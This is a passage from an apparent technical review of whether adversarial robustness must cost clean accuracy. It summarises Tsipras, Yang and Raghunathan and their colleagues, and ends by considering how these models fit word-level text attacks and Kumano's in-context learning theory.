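The idea that robustness must reduce accuracy is older than in-context learning. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known argument for it in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In their artificial task, one feature shows the correct label 95% of the time, and the attacker can't usefully change it. Thousands of other features are each only weakly related to the label. For example, there could be 10,000 of them, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct class and a standard deviation of 1. Each one alone would be right only about 51% of the time, but their average would be right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts each of these features by only 0.06 reverses their means, so their average almost always points to the wrong class.

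Any classifier for this task with a clean error of δ has an accuracy under attack of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack, and one with 96% is at most 76% accurate. On 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. To reach 99%, the classifier has to follow the weak features on most of these. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs look exactly like this 5%, so the classifier follows the weak features again, which are now wrong. The factor of 19 is the ratio of 95 to 5. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

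*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attacker doesn't produce adversarial examples. By its definition, an altered input must keep its true label, but these inputs have become typical of the other class. The same objection applies to some of TextFooler's rewrites.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real data resemble the artificial task. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the two most similar training images from different classes differed by 0.212 in at least one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031. After removing a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, they found comparable gaps in three other image collections.

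If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is both perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. This argument doesn't apply to the tasks of Tsipras and colleagues and of Kumano, because the classes in both overlap.

The proof that such a classifier exists doesn't show how to train it, because it assumes that the location of every class is already known. Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered a network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 83.5%, although the network classified 99.8% of its clean training images correctly. They attribute the drop to poor generalisation. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they added dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of the network during training. With one robust training method, dropout raised clean accuracy from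 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. This narrowed the gap in clean accuracy, but ordinary training with dropout still reached 96.7%. Dropout would probably not have helped the robust film-review classifier of Jia and colleagues, which fitted even its training reviews poorly.

A third explanation is that the training set is too small. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that correctly labelled extra examples can make a model worse even when a perfect model exists. Suppose the true rule gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, and the training data so far contain neither feature. A method that prefers small weights sets both to 0. Adding one altered example in which both features equal 1, with its correct value of 1, changes both weights to 0.5, the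 smallest that fit it. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If the features have average squares of 1 and 10 in ordinary data, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. If both average squares are 1, the error falls from 1 to 0.5.

As in Kumano's theory, the loss of clean accuracy disappears when all features vary equally. Here it also disappears with enough varied examples, since these would determine both weights. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced clean accuracy less as the training set grew. They also had an ordinary model label 500,000 extra images, then trained a robust model on those and the original data. Clean accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 87.3% with adversarial training alone and 95.2% with ordinary training. Accuracy under attack rose from 45.8% to 58.5%.

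Tsipras and colleagues had seen what looks like the reverse. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were scarce and reduced it when they were plentiful, much as in Kumano's simulations. Both patterns can occur. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study from the same year in which the loss of clean accuracy from resisting a weak attacker first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero, while the loss from resisting a strong attacker never disappears.

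The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. On some tasks, a robust model must lose some clean accuracy, but the loss measured on a particular task can still come mostly from the data or the training. Researchers haven't settled how much of the loss is unavoidable. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) recalls another suggested cause, that the model may be too limited to express a rule that is both accurate and robust. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

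### What these models leave out of real text

The separation that Yang and colleagues found in images doesn't carry over to text if the attacker may replace any word. Changing "none" to "one" can reverse the correct label, so a classifier that ignores every one-word change must get one of the two versions wrong. If the attacker has to keep the meaning, as with true synonyms, a perfect classifier would lose no accuracy by being robust, and any loss has to come from the data, the training or the model. Real attacks such as TextFooler fall between these two cases.

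Distance is also a poor description of what a text attacker does. In Kumano's task, the attacker can spread a small change over all the features, and the formula for t depends on this. A person who edits a review changes a few whole words and leaves the rest alone. One misspelling can move the model's internal numbers a long way, while a rewording that a reader would notice at once may hardly move them.

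Kumano's tasks also share the same u and S apart from the rotation, so pretraining can teach the model how much to discount a steady but weak signal. Sentiment and entailment tasks share no such structure. A word like "not" may be decisive in one task and irrelevant in another, and a language model also has to identify the task from the instruction. Kumano names the shared mean and covariance as a limitation, and adds that the practical value of adversarial pretraining at the scale of modern models is unknown.
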